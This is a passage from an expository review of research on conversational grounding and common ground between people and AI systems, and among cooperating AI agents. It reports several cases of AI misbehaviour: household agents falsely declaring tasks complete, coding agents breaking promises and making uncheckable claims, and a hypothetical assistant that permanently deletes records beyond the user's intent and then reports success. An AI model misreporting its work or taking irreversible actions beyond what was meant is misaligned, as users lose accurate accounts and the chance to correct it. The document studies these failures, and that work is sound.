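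Memory may be a problem in only some games. In the first tangram experiment, directors generally reused more of a description that had worked the time before, but GPT-5 did not do this with human matchers. It did with the second prompt, yet mixed pairs still lagged behind. GPT-5 also needed to use the record of the game to reach 99% with its own copy. In the basket game, by contrast, GPT-5.2 described baskets out of order even with the full conversation available. Zeng and colleagues' results cannot separate a failure to keep track of the task from a failure to agree on names.

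The success of the GPT-5 pairs doesn't rule out poor vision or show that GPT-5 sees what a person sees. If both copies mistake a figure's foot for a wing, one will describe it as a wing and the other can still recognise the figure. In an extreme case, Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents agreed almost perfectly even though their representations made little sense to people.

Pairs of a person and a model give better evidence. People who followed GPT-5.2's descriptions placed 85% of the baskets correctly in the first round, before the decline. The model must have seen the baskets well enough to describe them. It did worse when it followed a person's descriptions, so it may have more trouble understanding human descriptions than producing its own.

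Models also have trouble following conversations between people. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, transcripts of people matching pictures of dogs and baskets, and asked the models to pick out the same pictures. The best average accuracy in any round was 76.5%, and no model improved consistently as it read more rounds from the same pair. In Schober and Clark's 1989 experiment, which used different figures, human overhearers improved from about 80% to about 90%. The models' answers also seemed to depend on how the pictures were arranged on the page, which has no bearing on what the speakers meant, so these older models' difficulty was at least partly visual.

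Jones and colleagues suggest that a person and a model start with ways of interpreting the figures that are too different to build on, while two copies of a model share theirs. This explanation fits the poor results with baskets when different models were paired, and the finding that brevity did not close the gap. But Jones and colleagues reached it largely by eliminating other explanations, and they did not measure how GPT-5 interpreted each figure.

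This explanation alone also doesn't account for why people succeed. Knutsen and Le Bigot's pairs usually started with different views of a tangram but largely overcame the difference within a few rounds. Either GPT-5's view of the figures is further from a person's than two people's views are from each other, or GPT-5 is worse than people at adopting another view. Researchers could test this by asking both partners what they see in each figure before the game, as Knutsen and Le Bigot did. If starting views matter most, mixed pairs should do well on figures both partners see alike. If adopting another view is the problem, the gap with human pairs should be largest on figures the partners see differently, and it should not shrink with practice.

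### Training models to shorten

Models have had trouble shortening their descriptions since researchers first tested them in these games. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Opus, describe each of four similar photographs six times. Without instructions to be brief, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on, and the other two mostly repeated themselves. When told to give only as much information as the listener needed, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages but kept introducing new words. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude became brief and consistent only when explicitly told to shorten each message and reuse words from earlier ones. As a listener, though, GPT-4 understood people's descriptions more accurately as the game went on, even as those descriptions got shorter.

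Rewarding both success and brevity can produce this behaviour without such instructions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker and a listener, both based on the open model Gemma 3, play simulated games with four images. At each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target image, and the listener guessed the target from each one. Training then taught the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked over any that were longer or failed.

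Suppose the target is a photograph of a skateboarder, and another photograph also shows one. The listener can identify the target from "man in a red shirt" or "man in a red shirt on a skateboard", but not from "skateboarder", so the speaker learns to prefer the shorter of the two that work. On a later pass, the listener has already seen "red shirt" used for this photograph, so those two words may be enough, and the speaker comes to prefer them. Descriptions get shorter because the shared history lets shorter ones succeed, even though training never compares a description with earlier ones. Hawkins and colleagues' model of human speakers includes the same trade-off between brevity and success.

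Vaduguru and colleagues tested the trained speakers with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, messages became 41% shorter while success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Listeners also chose faster as the game went on. Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, were necessary. Speakers trained only on success were more accurate, but their messages for photographs grew 7% longer. When speakers were trained only on brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance.

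The tangram result bears on the gap between people and models because the model's shortened names worked for people. The games had only four figures, which made them easier than Jones and colleagues' games with ten. More importantly, Gemma could not at first give different tangrams distinct descriptions, so Vaduguru and colleagues began by training its vision on descriptions that people had written. Those descriptions came from single exchanges and contained no examples of shortening, but they showed the model what people tend to see in such figures. This speaker's success is consistent with the idea that partners need to see things in compatible ways before shorter names can help.

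Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, built two kinds of training examples from human conversation. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something at length and later refers to it more briefly. One kind of example trains the model to prefer the short form for a later mention. The other trains it to prefer the long form for a first mention, so that it does not use a short name before its partner can know what it means. The researchers also trained the model to put a special marker before each later mention.

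They then tested the models in a game without pictures, in which the speaker describes one of four everyday objects without naming it and the listener sees the four names as text. Ordinary models failed to shorten their messages here too, so vision alone cannot explain their wordiness in other games. After training, Gemma 2's messages shrank by 26% over six passes, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama 3.1's by 14%. Human speakers got down to 17 characters, excluding the 35.5% of human games in which speakers kept changing their descriptions, apparently because some thought the rules required it.

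Both training studies tested the model only as a speaker. Its partner picked an item and could not object, ask a question or suggest a better name, whereas Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matchers could do all three. The results show that training can make a model shorten its own names, but they don't show that a model can adopt a name from a person.

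## Do AI agents that talk to each other come to share a picture of the world?

Suppose Ana and Ben mean the same bay by "bay 3", but only Ben has seen that a fallen rack blocks it. Ana will send a pallet there unless he tells her.

### Why talking should help

Planning as a team is much harder when each agent can act only on its own observations. Suppose Ana and Ben each act three times. Before each action, each sees a private light that is red or green, then chooses between two actions. Ana's plan needs an action for each of the 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences of lights she might have seen so far. She therefore has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible plans, and together she and Ben have about 268 million possible pairs. They can't settle on a plan one sequence at a time, because Ana's best action after "red, green" depends on what Ben does after sequences she can't see.

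If the two agents tell each other the colour of every light, both know the same history, which is one of 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible histories. They can find the best of the four pairs of actions for each of the longest histories, then work backwards to the shorter ones. This takes only 84 × 4 = 336 evaluations.

Cleverer methods avoid checking every pair of plans, but in the worst case the difference remains. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete. The best known general methods can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential in the size of the problem. Planning with pooled observations is PSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) uses this contrast to explain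 why agents with partial views should gain from talking. The argument assumes that messages are free, true and complete, and that both agents read them the same way. It also concerns the best possible plans, which language models may not come close to with either separate or pooled observations.

### Two robots in a house

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür then tested whether language models gain anything in practice from talking to each other. They used PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated homes. In one task, the agents must put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. One agent is a four-legged robot and the other is a humanoid, and each has its own language model to choose its actions. Only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on. The simulator carries out every movement without error, so failures come from the agents' choices.

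The agents start in different rooms. Each keeps a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it has found, and adds to it while exploring. The experiment compared three arrangements:

- In the silent condition, the agents cannot send messages.
- With costed dialogue, an agent that sends a message gives up an action.
- With free dialogue, an agent can attach a message to any action.

In both dialogue conditions, the instructions either told the agents to write sparingly or encouraged them to write more.

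Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared sets of things to find out whether the agents' maps came to match. V₀ and V₁ are the sets of things each agent has seen, and B₀ and B₁ are those each has seen or heard about from its partner.

- The overlap of what both have seen is the number of things in both V₀ and V₁, divided by the number in either.
- The overlap of what both have seen or heard about is the same fraction for B₀ and B₁.
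- The second overlap minus the first is meant to show what dialogue adds.

Suppose the robot has seen a shelf, a kettle and a cup, and the humanoid has seen the same shelf, a lamp and a book. Of these five objects, only the shelf is in both sets, so the first overlap is 0.20. The table shows how the robot's next message changes the other two numbers.

| The robot mentions | Seen by both | Seen or heard about by both | Difference |
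|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0 |
| The kettle | 1/5 = 0.20 | 2/5 = 0.40 | +0.20 |
| A backpack that neither has seen | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/6 = 0.17 | −0.03 |
| The kettle and the backpack | 1/5 = 0.20 | 2/6 = 0.33 | +0.13 |

A mention is grounded if at least one of the agents has seen the thing. The paper also reports the difference excluding ungrounded mentions, such as the backpack.

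### Less duplication, fewer finished tasks

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet choosing the actions, costed dialogue almost eliminated duplicated actions but lowered task success from 0.706 to 0.529.

| Condition | Task success | Duplicated actions | Messages per task | Overlap, seen | Overlap, seen or heard about | Difference, grounded mentions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
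| Costed, sparing | 0.529 | 0.015 | 3.8 | 0.67 | 0.51 | +0.19 |
| Costed, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.000 | 4.2 | 0.72 | 0.57 | +0.17 |
| Free, sparing | 0.412 | 0.224 | 13.4 | 0.65 | 0.61 | +0.06 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.014 | 19.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | +0.12 |

Costed dialogue also lowered success for the other two models, by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. For Sonnet, the average share of a task's goals that the agents met fell from 76% to 72%, much less than the fall in the share of tasks they completed. Pairs that talked therefore often left a task nearly finished. In several episodes, one agent reported that a phase was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped.

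Between 60% and 69% of mentions named things that neither agent had seen. Dialogue lowered the overlap in every condition when all mentions were counted, but raised it when only grounded mentions were counted. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that grounded messages bring the agents' pictures of the world closer together and that ungrounded messages cancel the gain.

Even counting grounded mentions, talking agents had less overlap than silent ones in every dialogue condition. With costed dialogue and sparing messages, the overlap was 0.86 (0.67 plus 0.19 from grounded mentions), compared with 0.92 for silent pairs. Silent agents had explored so much of the house by the end that talking could have added little. A lower overlap isn't always bad, since an agent can save time by skipping a room its partner has described, but agents that stopped early also had less time to look around.

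### A kettle that nobody moved

In one episode, two agents had to take an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then put all three on a chair in the dining room. A silent pair met 83% of the goals, but the pair with free dialogue met none.

1. On the first step, the robot reported that the kettle was already in the entryway, although it had not moved anything. The humanoid reported that it could not find the kettle in the kitchen.
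2. On the second step, they swapped positions. The humanoid confirmed that this phase was complete, while the robot reported that it could not move the kettle because it did not know where it was.
3. The humanoid corrected the robot, and the robot accepted the correction.
4. Neither could find the lamp, so they agreed to skip it. They skipped the backpack too.
5. The humanoid reported that it had fetched the kettle from the entryway and was putting it on a chair.

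According to the paper, the simulator's state never contained an electric kettle, but the silent pair's score suggests that the object existed under another name.

By the fifth step, the two agents did share a picture of the house, but this common ground was false, like that of the two people who take it for granted that Napoleon was Greek. Each agent had found evidence against the robot's first report but dropped that evidence when the other contradicted it.

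### What the overlap misses

The overlap measure barely detects this failure. It counts a mention only if the agent uses the simulator's exact name for an object, such as "toy_pineapple_0", and these agents mostly wrote ordinary phrases like "the lamp". Another language model found many more mentions in a sample of 60 messages. The overlap measure had caught 73% of them with costed dialogue but only 15% with free dialogue.

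The measure also does not cover where things are or what state they are in. If both agents know about a kettle, they count as matching on it, even if one believes it is in the kitchen and the other believes it is in the entryway.

Another problem is that the effect of an ungrounded mention on the overlap depends on whether the partner repeats it. When the robot mentions the backpack, the paper's rule adds it to the humanoid's set but not to the robot's own, so the overlap falls from 0.20 to 0.17. If the humanoid repeats the word, the backpack enters the robot's set too. The sets then share two things out of six, and the overlap rises to 0.33 even though the claim is still false. The same rise would occur without the repetition if the rule also counted the robot's mention as something the robot believed in.

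Suppose the agents have seen *a* things in common out of *u* in total, and their messages add *g* things only the sender had seen and *h* things neither had seen. If nobody repeats the latter, the overlap score changes from a/u to (a + g)/(u + h), so it falls whenever g/h is less than a/u. With costed dialogue, a/u was 0.67, and the messages contained 59 mentions of things only the sender had seen and 337 of things neither had seen, a ratio of 0.18. The comparison is rough because these are mentions rather than distinct things, but it makes the negative result unsurprising.

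Some ungrounded mentions are forecasts rather than false claims. An agent that writes "I will look for the lamp" is naming something from its instructions that nobody has found yet, and the paper groups such mentions with hallucinations. The paper also seems to misclassify some mentions. In the toy pineapple task, which the talking pair completed, the robot had just put the pineapple on a kitchen counter. Its message named the pineapple, the counter, the kitchen and the toy food. The paper classes two of these four as things that neither agent had seen, so at least one of the two was the pineapple, the counter or the kitchen, all of which the robot had just used. Out-of-date copies of the agents' maps could explain this.

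The same issue affects another of the paper's measures, which is meant to show whether senders choose to mention things their partners lack. The score is the percentage of all mentions that name something only the sender has seen, minus the percentage of such things among everything the sender has seen. It was −0.085 with costed dialogue and −0.232 with free dialogue. Negative scores could mean that agents preferred to repeat what both already knew, but ungrounded mentions also lower the score. With costed dialogue, 12% of all mentions named something only the sender had seen, which implies that such things made up about 20% of what senders had seen. Among mentions of things the sender had actually seen, the share was 35%, so by this rough calculation these agents did favour what their partners lacked. With free dialogue, the corresponding share was 25%, below the implied 31%, and agents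 often sent nearly identical status reports repeatedly.

Comparing each agent's map with both the real house and its partner's map would distinguish agents whose maps contain different correct information from agents whose maps share an error.

### How strong is the evidence that talking did harm?

Task success does not depend on these measures, so it is better evidence than the overlap. The fall in duplicated actions is harder to interpret. An action counts as duplicated if both agents choose the same action with the same target at the same moment. Silent agents did this 94% of the time and still completed 71% of tasks, so much of the duplication must have been harmless. The measure also excludes clashes between different actions, such as one agent putting a cup away while the other takes it out. And an agent that uses its turn to send a message probably cannot duplicate its partner's action,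 in which case even meaningless messages would reduce duplication.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür ran 100 tasks with Sonnet but left out 20 that never ended in at least one dialogue condition. Leaving these out understates the harm from talking if silent pairs completed many of them, but exaggerates it if the tasks were too hard for all pairs.

The published success rates do not fit the remaining 80 tasks either. All five match a whole number of successes out of 51 (36, 27, 24, 21 and 20). If 51 is the true number, the drop with sparing costed dialogue was nine tasks. For Mistral Large, a drop of 0.050 would be four tasks in 80. The paper reports a statistically significant drop for every model, but even if only four outcomes changed, all for the worse, chance would make all four change in the same direction about one time in eight.

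The experiment shows that agents can talk to each other and still picture a house differently. All three models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

### Sharing maps without words

A later experiment on the same benchmark, reported in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), removed the possibility of false messages by replacing dialogue with automatic sharing. Whenever two agents were in the same room, the simulator updated both maps with the true position and state of every object that either agent knew about. The researchers ran 1,000 tasks with each of four models.

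| Model | Success, separate maps | Success, shared maps | Steps, separate maps | Steps, shared maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 54.3% | 4,214 | 4,914 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 76.9% | 3,056 | 3,041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% | 79.9% | 4,118 | 3,081 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 3,857 | 2,951 |

Perfect sharing saved the two strongest models about a quarter of their time but did not help them complete more tasks. Agents in these houses can eventually find everything themselves, so a partner's knowledge mainly saves them search time. This makes it less surprising that talking did not raise success in the earlier experiment, but it does not explain why success fell.

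The weakest model did worse with shared maps. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that it could not make sense of objects that appeared or moved on its map with no sign of who was responsible. When it could also see what its partner was doing, its success rate rose to 62.3%. By contrast, asking agents to predict their partner's next action lowered success rates in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and shared information.

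### When no agent can find out alone

Talking matters more when an agent has no other way to get a fact. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), two agents each received a map of the same maze with about half of the squares hidden. Together the maps showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on every move. Most of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one agent saw both maps.

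In one game, two Grok 3 agents could not combine their maps because one wrote positions as row then column and the other as column then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way, so agreeing on them did not expose the mismatch. Garrod and Anderson's "C 3" had the same problem. A single opening message from a stronger model, o3, set out the coordinate scheme and the starting point, and it substantially improved the results of two weaker models. o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it could not have given them the route.

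Agents must also choose messages that carry the right information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both truthfully answer 50% and learn nothing, whereas naming the connectors lets them tell whether the order was filled correctly. In a larger version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while sharing the facts gave 60.

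Chu and Shen also found a case where a conversation beats a single message. One agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries, and the other knows which entry they need. For a table of 64 entries, the first agent must send up to 64 bits unless the second asks for a particular entry. Asking takes 6 bits, and the reply takes one. With messages limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly when one asked first, and 74 when neither did. The advantage disappeared when a compact code let the whole table fit into one message.

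However, an agent can receive the facts it needs and still answer incorrectly. When the table had 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model received all the facts but got only 22 of 25 answers right until Chu and Shen let it reason for longer.

The form in which agents receive facts also affects how well they coordinate. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents plan menus when each agent knew only some of the guests' preferences and available ingredients. When the facts were given as numbers, pairs scored 96 out of 100, and a single agent with all the facts scored 97. When preferences were described in words, pairs scored 56 and the single agent scored 91. Nearly all of the drop in the pairs' score came from the 40% of tasks in which they produced no valid menu. They averaged about 93 on the rest.

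Agents that don't know which facts their partners lack have a harder problem. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of agents 65 decisions in which the facts everyone knew favored the wrong option. In one, a town must evacuate and the bridge looks safe, but only one agent knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

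On three of the tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 0.8% to 23.3% and that of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%. When they had every fact from the start, GPT-4.1 groups scored 73.3% and human groups 60.4%. Discussion therefore closed about 31% of the gap to the full-information score for GPT-4.1 and 54% for people.

A team can also make a correct decision while holding a false picture of the situation. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), teams had to answer a question about a patient or a disaster from scattered evidence, some of it misleading. They were right 64.7% of the time on average, but scored 43.1% when asked to reconstruct the facts. The current question often did not depend on the facts they had wrong, just as Ana and Ben can agree about bay 4 while counting from opposite ends. Requiring agents to check conflicting claims before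 adding them to the shared record improved the reconstruction by 83% in relative terms and the answers by 18%.

### Agents that write code together

Programmers increasingly face this problem with coding agents, which change a shared codebase while others are working on it. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests whose solutions had to work together. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Each half looks correct on its own and the two merge without conflicts, but the combined program fails.

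The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. In the second column, the agents' requests call for incompatible changes to the same code, although a joint solution exists.

| Arrangement | Requests that must fit together | Requests that compete |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 63% | 20% |
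| Two agents with inboxes and agreed checkpoints | 77% | 32% |
| Two agents that also know each other's request | 83% | 56% |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 77% | 54% |

Messages alone made no statistically reliable difference for Opus. Across six set-ups with open models, they modestly raised the success rate on requests that must fit together, from 58% when agents only knew of each other to 66% when they also exchanged messages.

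Opus agents mostly discussed the right things. When their requests had to fit together, 74% of their conversations reached a concrete agreement on names, the form of the data or who would edit what. But the agents left about a third of the messages unread, and read less than a quarter before making their own first edit. By the time an agent read a message, it had often built its half on a guess. In 53% of the failures on these requests, the halves merged but used different names, inputs or forms of data.

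Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found in *CooperBench* that messages between coding agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate, similar to the effect of dialogue on the household robots. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed 25% of joint tasks, about half the rate of one agent working alone. Some agents broke explicit promises or made claims about their code that their partner could not check.

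A shared record can save agents from having to rely on such claims. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) reports that coding agents still repeated each other's work when they could only announce which task they were taking, but not when they also had a shared record of the project's state. But agents can also misread a record. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 15% of hand-offs when it saw only the code, and in 30% when it also saw the history of the first agent's edits. The second agent often judged those edits against its own request and treated them as failed attempts to carry it out.

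## How can a person and an AI system find and repair a mismatch in meaning?

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant with access to the warehouse's customer database to "remove the old records". The list that staff search every day has grown too long, and she wants to archive the records of customers who have not ordered for five years. The assistant replies that it will remove the old records. It then permanently deletes every record created more than five years ago and reports that it has removed the old records. Ana thanks it. On Monday a woman who has been a customer for ten years phones about last week's order, and Ben cannot find her address.

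Ana and the assistant used the same words, so nothing in the exchange showed her that they meant different things by "remove" and "old". The request could have failed in other ways too. In each row of the table, they agree on everything except the mismatch in that row.

| Mismatch | Ana | The assistant | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Remove" means archive | "Remove" means delete | Ask whether she could get a record back tomorrow |
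| Object | Customers with no order in five years | Customers who joined over five years ago | Show her the selected records |
| State of the world | Knows that last month's orders are still on paper | Has only the orders in the database | Tell her the date of the latest order it can see |
| Purpose | Wants a shorter list for staff | Works to free disk space, and stops when there is enough | Tell her what will be different when the job is done |

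A check for one mismatch can miss another. Ana could approve a list of names without learning that the assistant is about to delete them.

*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) gives similar examples for a person and a software agent monitoring an airspace together. "The threats on the left" could mean the left of the screen or the left of a friendly aircraft. The agent may also follow an old rule about which aircraft to inspect after the operator has learned a new one. Wray and colleagues rank differences in perception and out-of-date procedures among the most pressing problems, but they base this largely on their experience of building such systems.

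### How often models ask

The acts that people use for conversational grounding include these:

- An acknowledgement signals understanding, as in "OK".
- A clarification question tries to head off a misunderstanding, as in "Do you mean delete or archive?"
- A follow-up question builds on what the partner said, as in "Should I do the suppliers as well?"
- A repair corrects a misunderstanding, as in "No, I meant archive them."

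Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how often people and GPT-3.5 used the first three acts. They took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support chats, English lessons and appeals for charity. Whenever the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, GPT-3.5 received the real conversation so far and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both versions. The table gives the share of messages that contained each act, with people first and GPT-3.5 second.

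| | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9%, 10.8% | 12.9%, 1.1% | 3.1%, 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0%, 11.6% | 16.6%, 5.7% | 3.8%, 0.6% |
| Charity appeals | 8.2%, 1.7% | 6.1%, 1.8% | 0.3%, 0% |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. Part of the cause seems to be training on preferences, in which a model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers. As Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model this way, its use of all three acts matched people's less and less. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers in the training data and 18.4% of the rejected ones. A rater who sees only one reply has little reason to reward a question whose benefit comes later.

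In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled real conversations from two services built on OpenAI models and from a collection in which a person played the assistant. Users of the models asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs.

This threefold gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because users and assistants have different roles. The people who played assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, though their tasks may have been clearer. Users corrected or restated their requests in up to 23% of turns with the models but at most 7% with human assistants, so the models probably had more to clarify.

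Other differences hold up better in a comparison between models and human assistants. Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while human assistants did so in 5%. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as models did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did.

The models in the later study also acknowledged too much, whereas GPT-3.5 had acknowledged too little. But the earlier study counted only messages that did nothing except acknowledge, while the later one also counted replies that repeat part of the request, such as "I can help you write a story". The assistant's first reply to Ana also repeated part of her request.

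Users were also more likely to correct the model or restate a request if they had just done so. In one of the services, the chance that a user's turn was a correction or restatement was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% straight after another such turn. In the other, the chances were 8% and 32%. This does not prove that the first failure caused the second, since a difficult request could cause both. But a user who has just corrected a model has good reason to check its next answer more carefully.

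Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests. They trained a program to predict from a request alone whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up. If it predicts that they would, a model passes by asking a suitable question first. Models from 2024 and early 2025 almost always answered directly, so they passed 96% of the cases that needed no question and 2% of the rest.

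Some of those failures are debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" is counted as a request that calls for clarification, but many people would rather read a list of causes than answer a question first. A user's later question does not show that the model should have asked for clarification earlier. Other requests, such as code with no instructions, are much harder to answer without asking.

### Why "OK" proves little

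A reply is good evidence of understanding only if a partner who had misunderstood would probably have replied differently. In *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) describe asking BlenderBot, an early chatbot, whether it knew Blender. BlenderBot took this to mean the 3D graphics software. When they said they did not mean the software, it replied "Oh, I see". But when they explained that they meant the chatbot, it said it liked using it to make 3D models. "Oh, I see" was a suitable reply to the correction, but BlenderBot was still interpreting "Blender" as the software.

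Some invented numbers show how much a reply can tell Ana. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant has understood her. It would say "OK" 98% of the time if it had, and 95% of the time if it had not. After an "OK", the chance that it has understood is

(0.7 × 0.98) ÷ (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95), or about 71%.

Now suppose she checks a random five of the records it selected. If it has understood her, all five will be right. If it has misunderstood but 60% of its selections are still right by luck, the chance that all five are right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Finding five correct records therefore raises the chance that it has understood which ones she means to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.08), or about 97%.

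Random samples are poor at catching rare mistakes. If one selection in 100 were wrong, a random sample of five records would look right 95% of the time. Ana would do better to check a case where the likely readings give different results, such as a customer who joined ten years ago and ordered last week. That record shows whether she and the assistant mean the same thing by "old", just as a corner box distinguishes the numbering schemes in the maze game.

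| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "OK" | Almost any mismatch |
| The same words | "I will remove the old records" | Anything except mishearing |
| Different words | "I will permanently delete accounts opened before December 2021" | Mistaken facts |
| Pointing | A list of the selected records | What will happen to them |
| Test case | The assistant processes one record and Ana inspects the result | Cases unlike that one |
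| Predicted consequence | "Staff will see 900 names, and nobody can restore the others" | Effects that neither has thought of |

This comparison is based on reasoning, not an experiment. It also assumes that the assistant will do what it describes. A language model can write an accurate paraphrase and then run a command that does something else, and only the test case would reveal the discrepancy.

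Clark and Brennan consider a fitting reply to be usually excellent evidence of understanding, because an answer shows how the listener took the question. But when the listener is a program that acts, it may respond by carrying out the deletion, and Ana then sees how it took her request too late to correct it.

### A puzzle with and without a shared view

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment that allows a comparison between partners who can see each other's actions and partners who have only words. Forty people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. One partner, the helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had 24 pieces, many of them similar, and had to build the pattern from the helper's instructions. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same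 pieces in new arrangements.

Half the people were helpers and half were workers. In half the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the worker's progress whenever the worker reported a move. Poelitz and colleagues recorded whether the finished pattern matched the target exactly, how many words and turns the pair used, how they referred to the pieces, and how often they proposed, questioned, repaired and accepted references.

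Pairs with the shared view solved significantly more puzzles. Neither group improved significantly from one puzzle to the next, although the same four pieces kept coming back. Human helpers with the shared view used fewer words over time, but without a significant gain in accuracy.

In earlier experiments with two people, partners who lost the shared view talked more to make up for it. Pairs that included GPT-4.1 did not, and they clarified and repaired misunderstandings less often. The transcripts suggest one reason. When a human worker without a shared view placed a piece and asked, "is that right?", GPT-4.1 answered that it could not see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece, though it could have asked what the board looked like.

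In another game, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a striped piece after placing it, then had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. The two had interpreted the correction differently. Poelitz and colleagues treat the lapse as a forgotten repair, but the person had never said that the rotation should carry over to later puzzles.

People also adapted to the model. GPT-4.1's messages included the code numbers it needed to move the pieces, and some people began to write instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". A code number is less ambiguous than "the striped one", but the person has to remember or look up which piece it refers to.

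Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and no human pairs played this version for comparison. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 also fell short of human partners in the mixed reference games. The benefit of the shared view is the firmest result, and it supports letting people see an assistant's actions as well as its account of them.

### What teammates owe each other

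In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue that partners need an agreement, usually unspoken, to keep their coordination working, which they call the Basic Compact. Partners must be able to predict each other, keep enough common ground and redirect each other when conditions change. They must also try to repair any loss of common ground and give notice if they drop out.

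In their example of a two-car convoy, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he plans to follow Alice. If a friend arranged this for them, Bob may not be sure that Alice agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and leave, while she circles back to look for him. A direct agreement would have obliged each to tell the other before leaving.

By this standard, Ana's assistant should say how it has understood the request and what it will do next. It should tell her if the database has changed since she last looked, and let her stop it partway through. Klein and colleagues drew these duties from conversation, relay races, road traffic and football coaching, so the duties are a proposal for AI systems rather than a finding about them.

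The duties are hardest to meet when an instruction passes through several systems. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more serious reading. The ministry's assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister reads a summary that doesn't mention any doubt. Nobody asks the head of state which reading was intended.

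### A record of what each term refers to

Ana could catch more mismatches if the assistant kept a visible list of what it takes her words to mean. Bingham (2026) designed such a record for the tangram game in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*. The record sorts possible links between a description and a figure into those agreed, under negotiation and ruled out.

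1. The program turns a description into a web search for images and compares the results with each figure.
2. If several figures fit, it lists the links as under negotiation. Later descriptions can narrow them down.
3. If only one fits, it moves that link to the agreed set and rules out the others.

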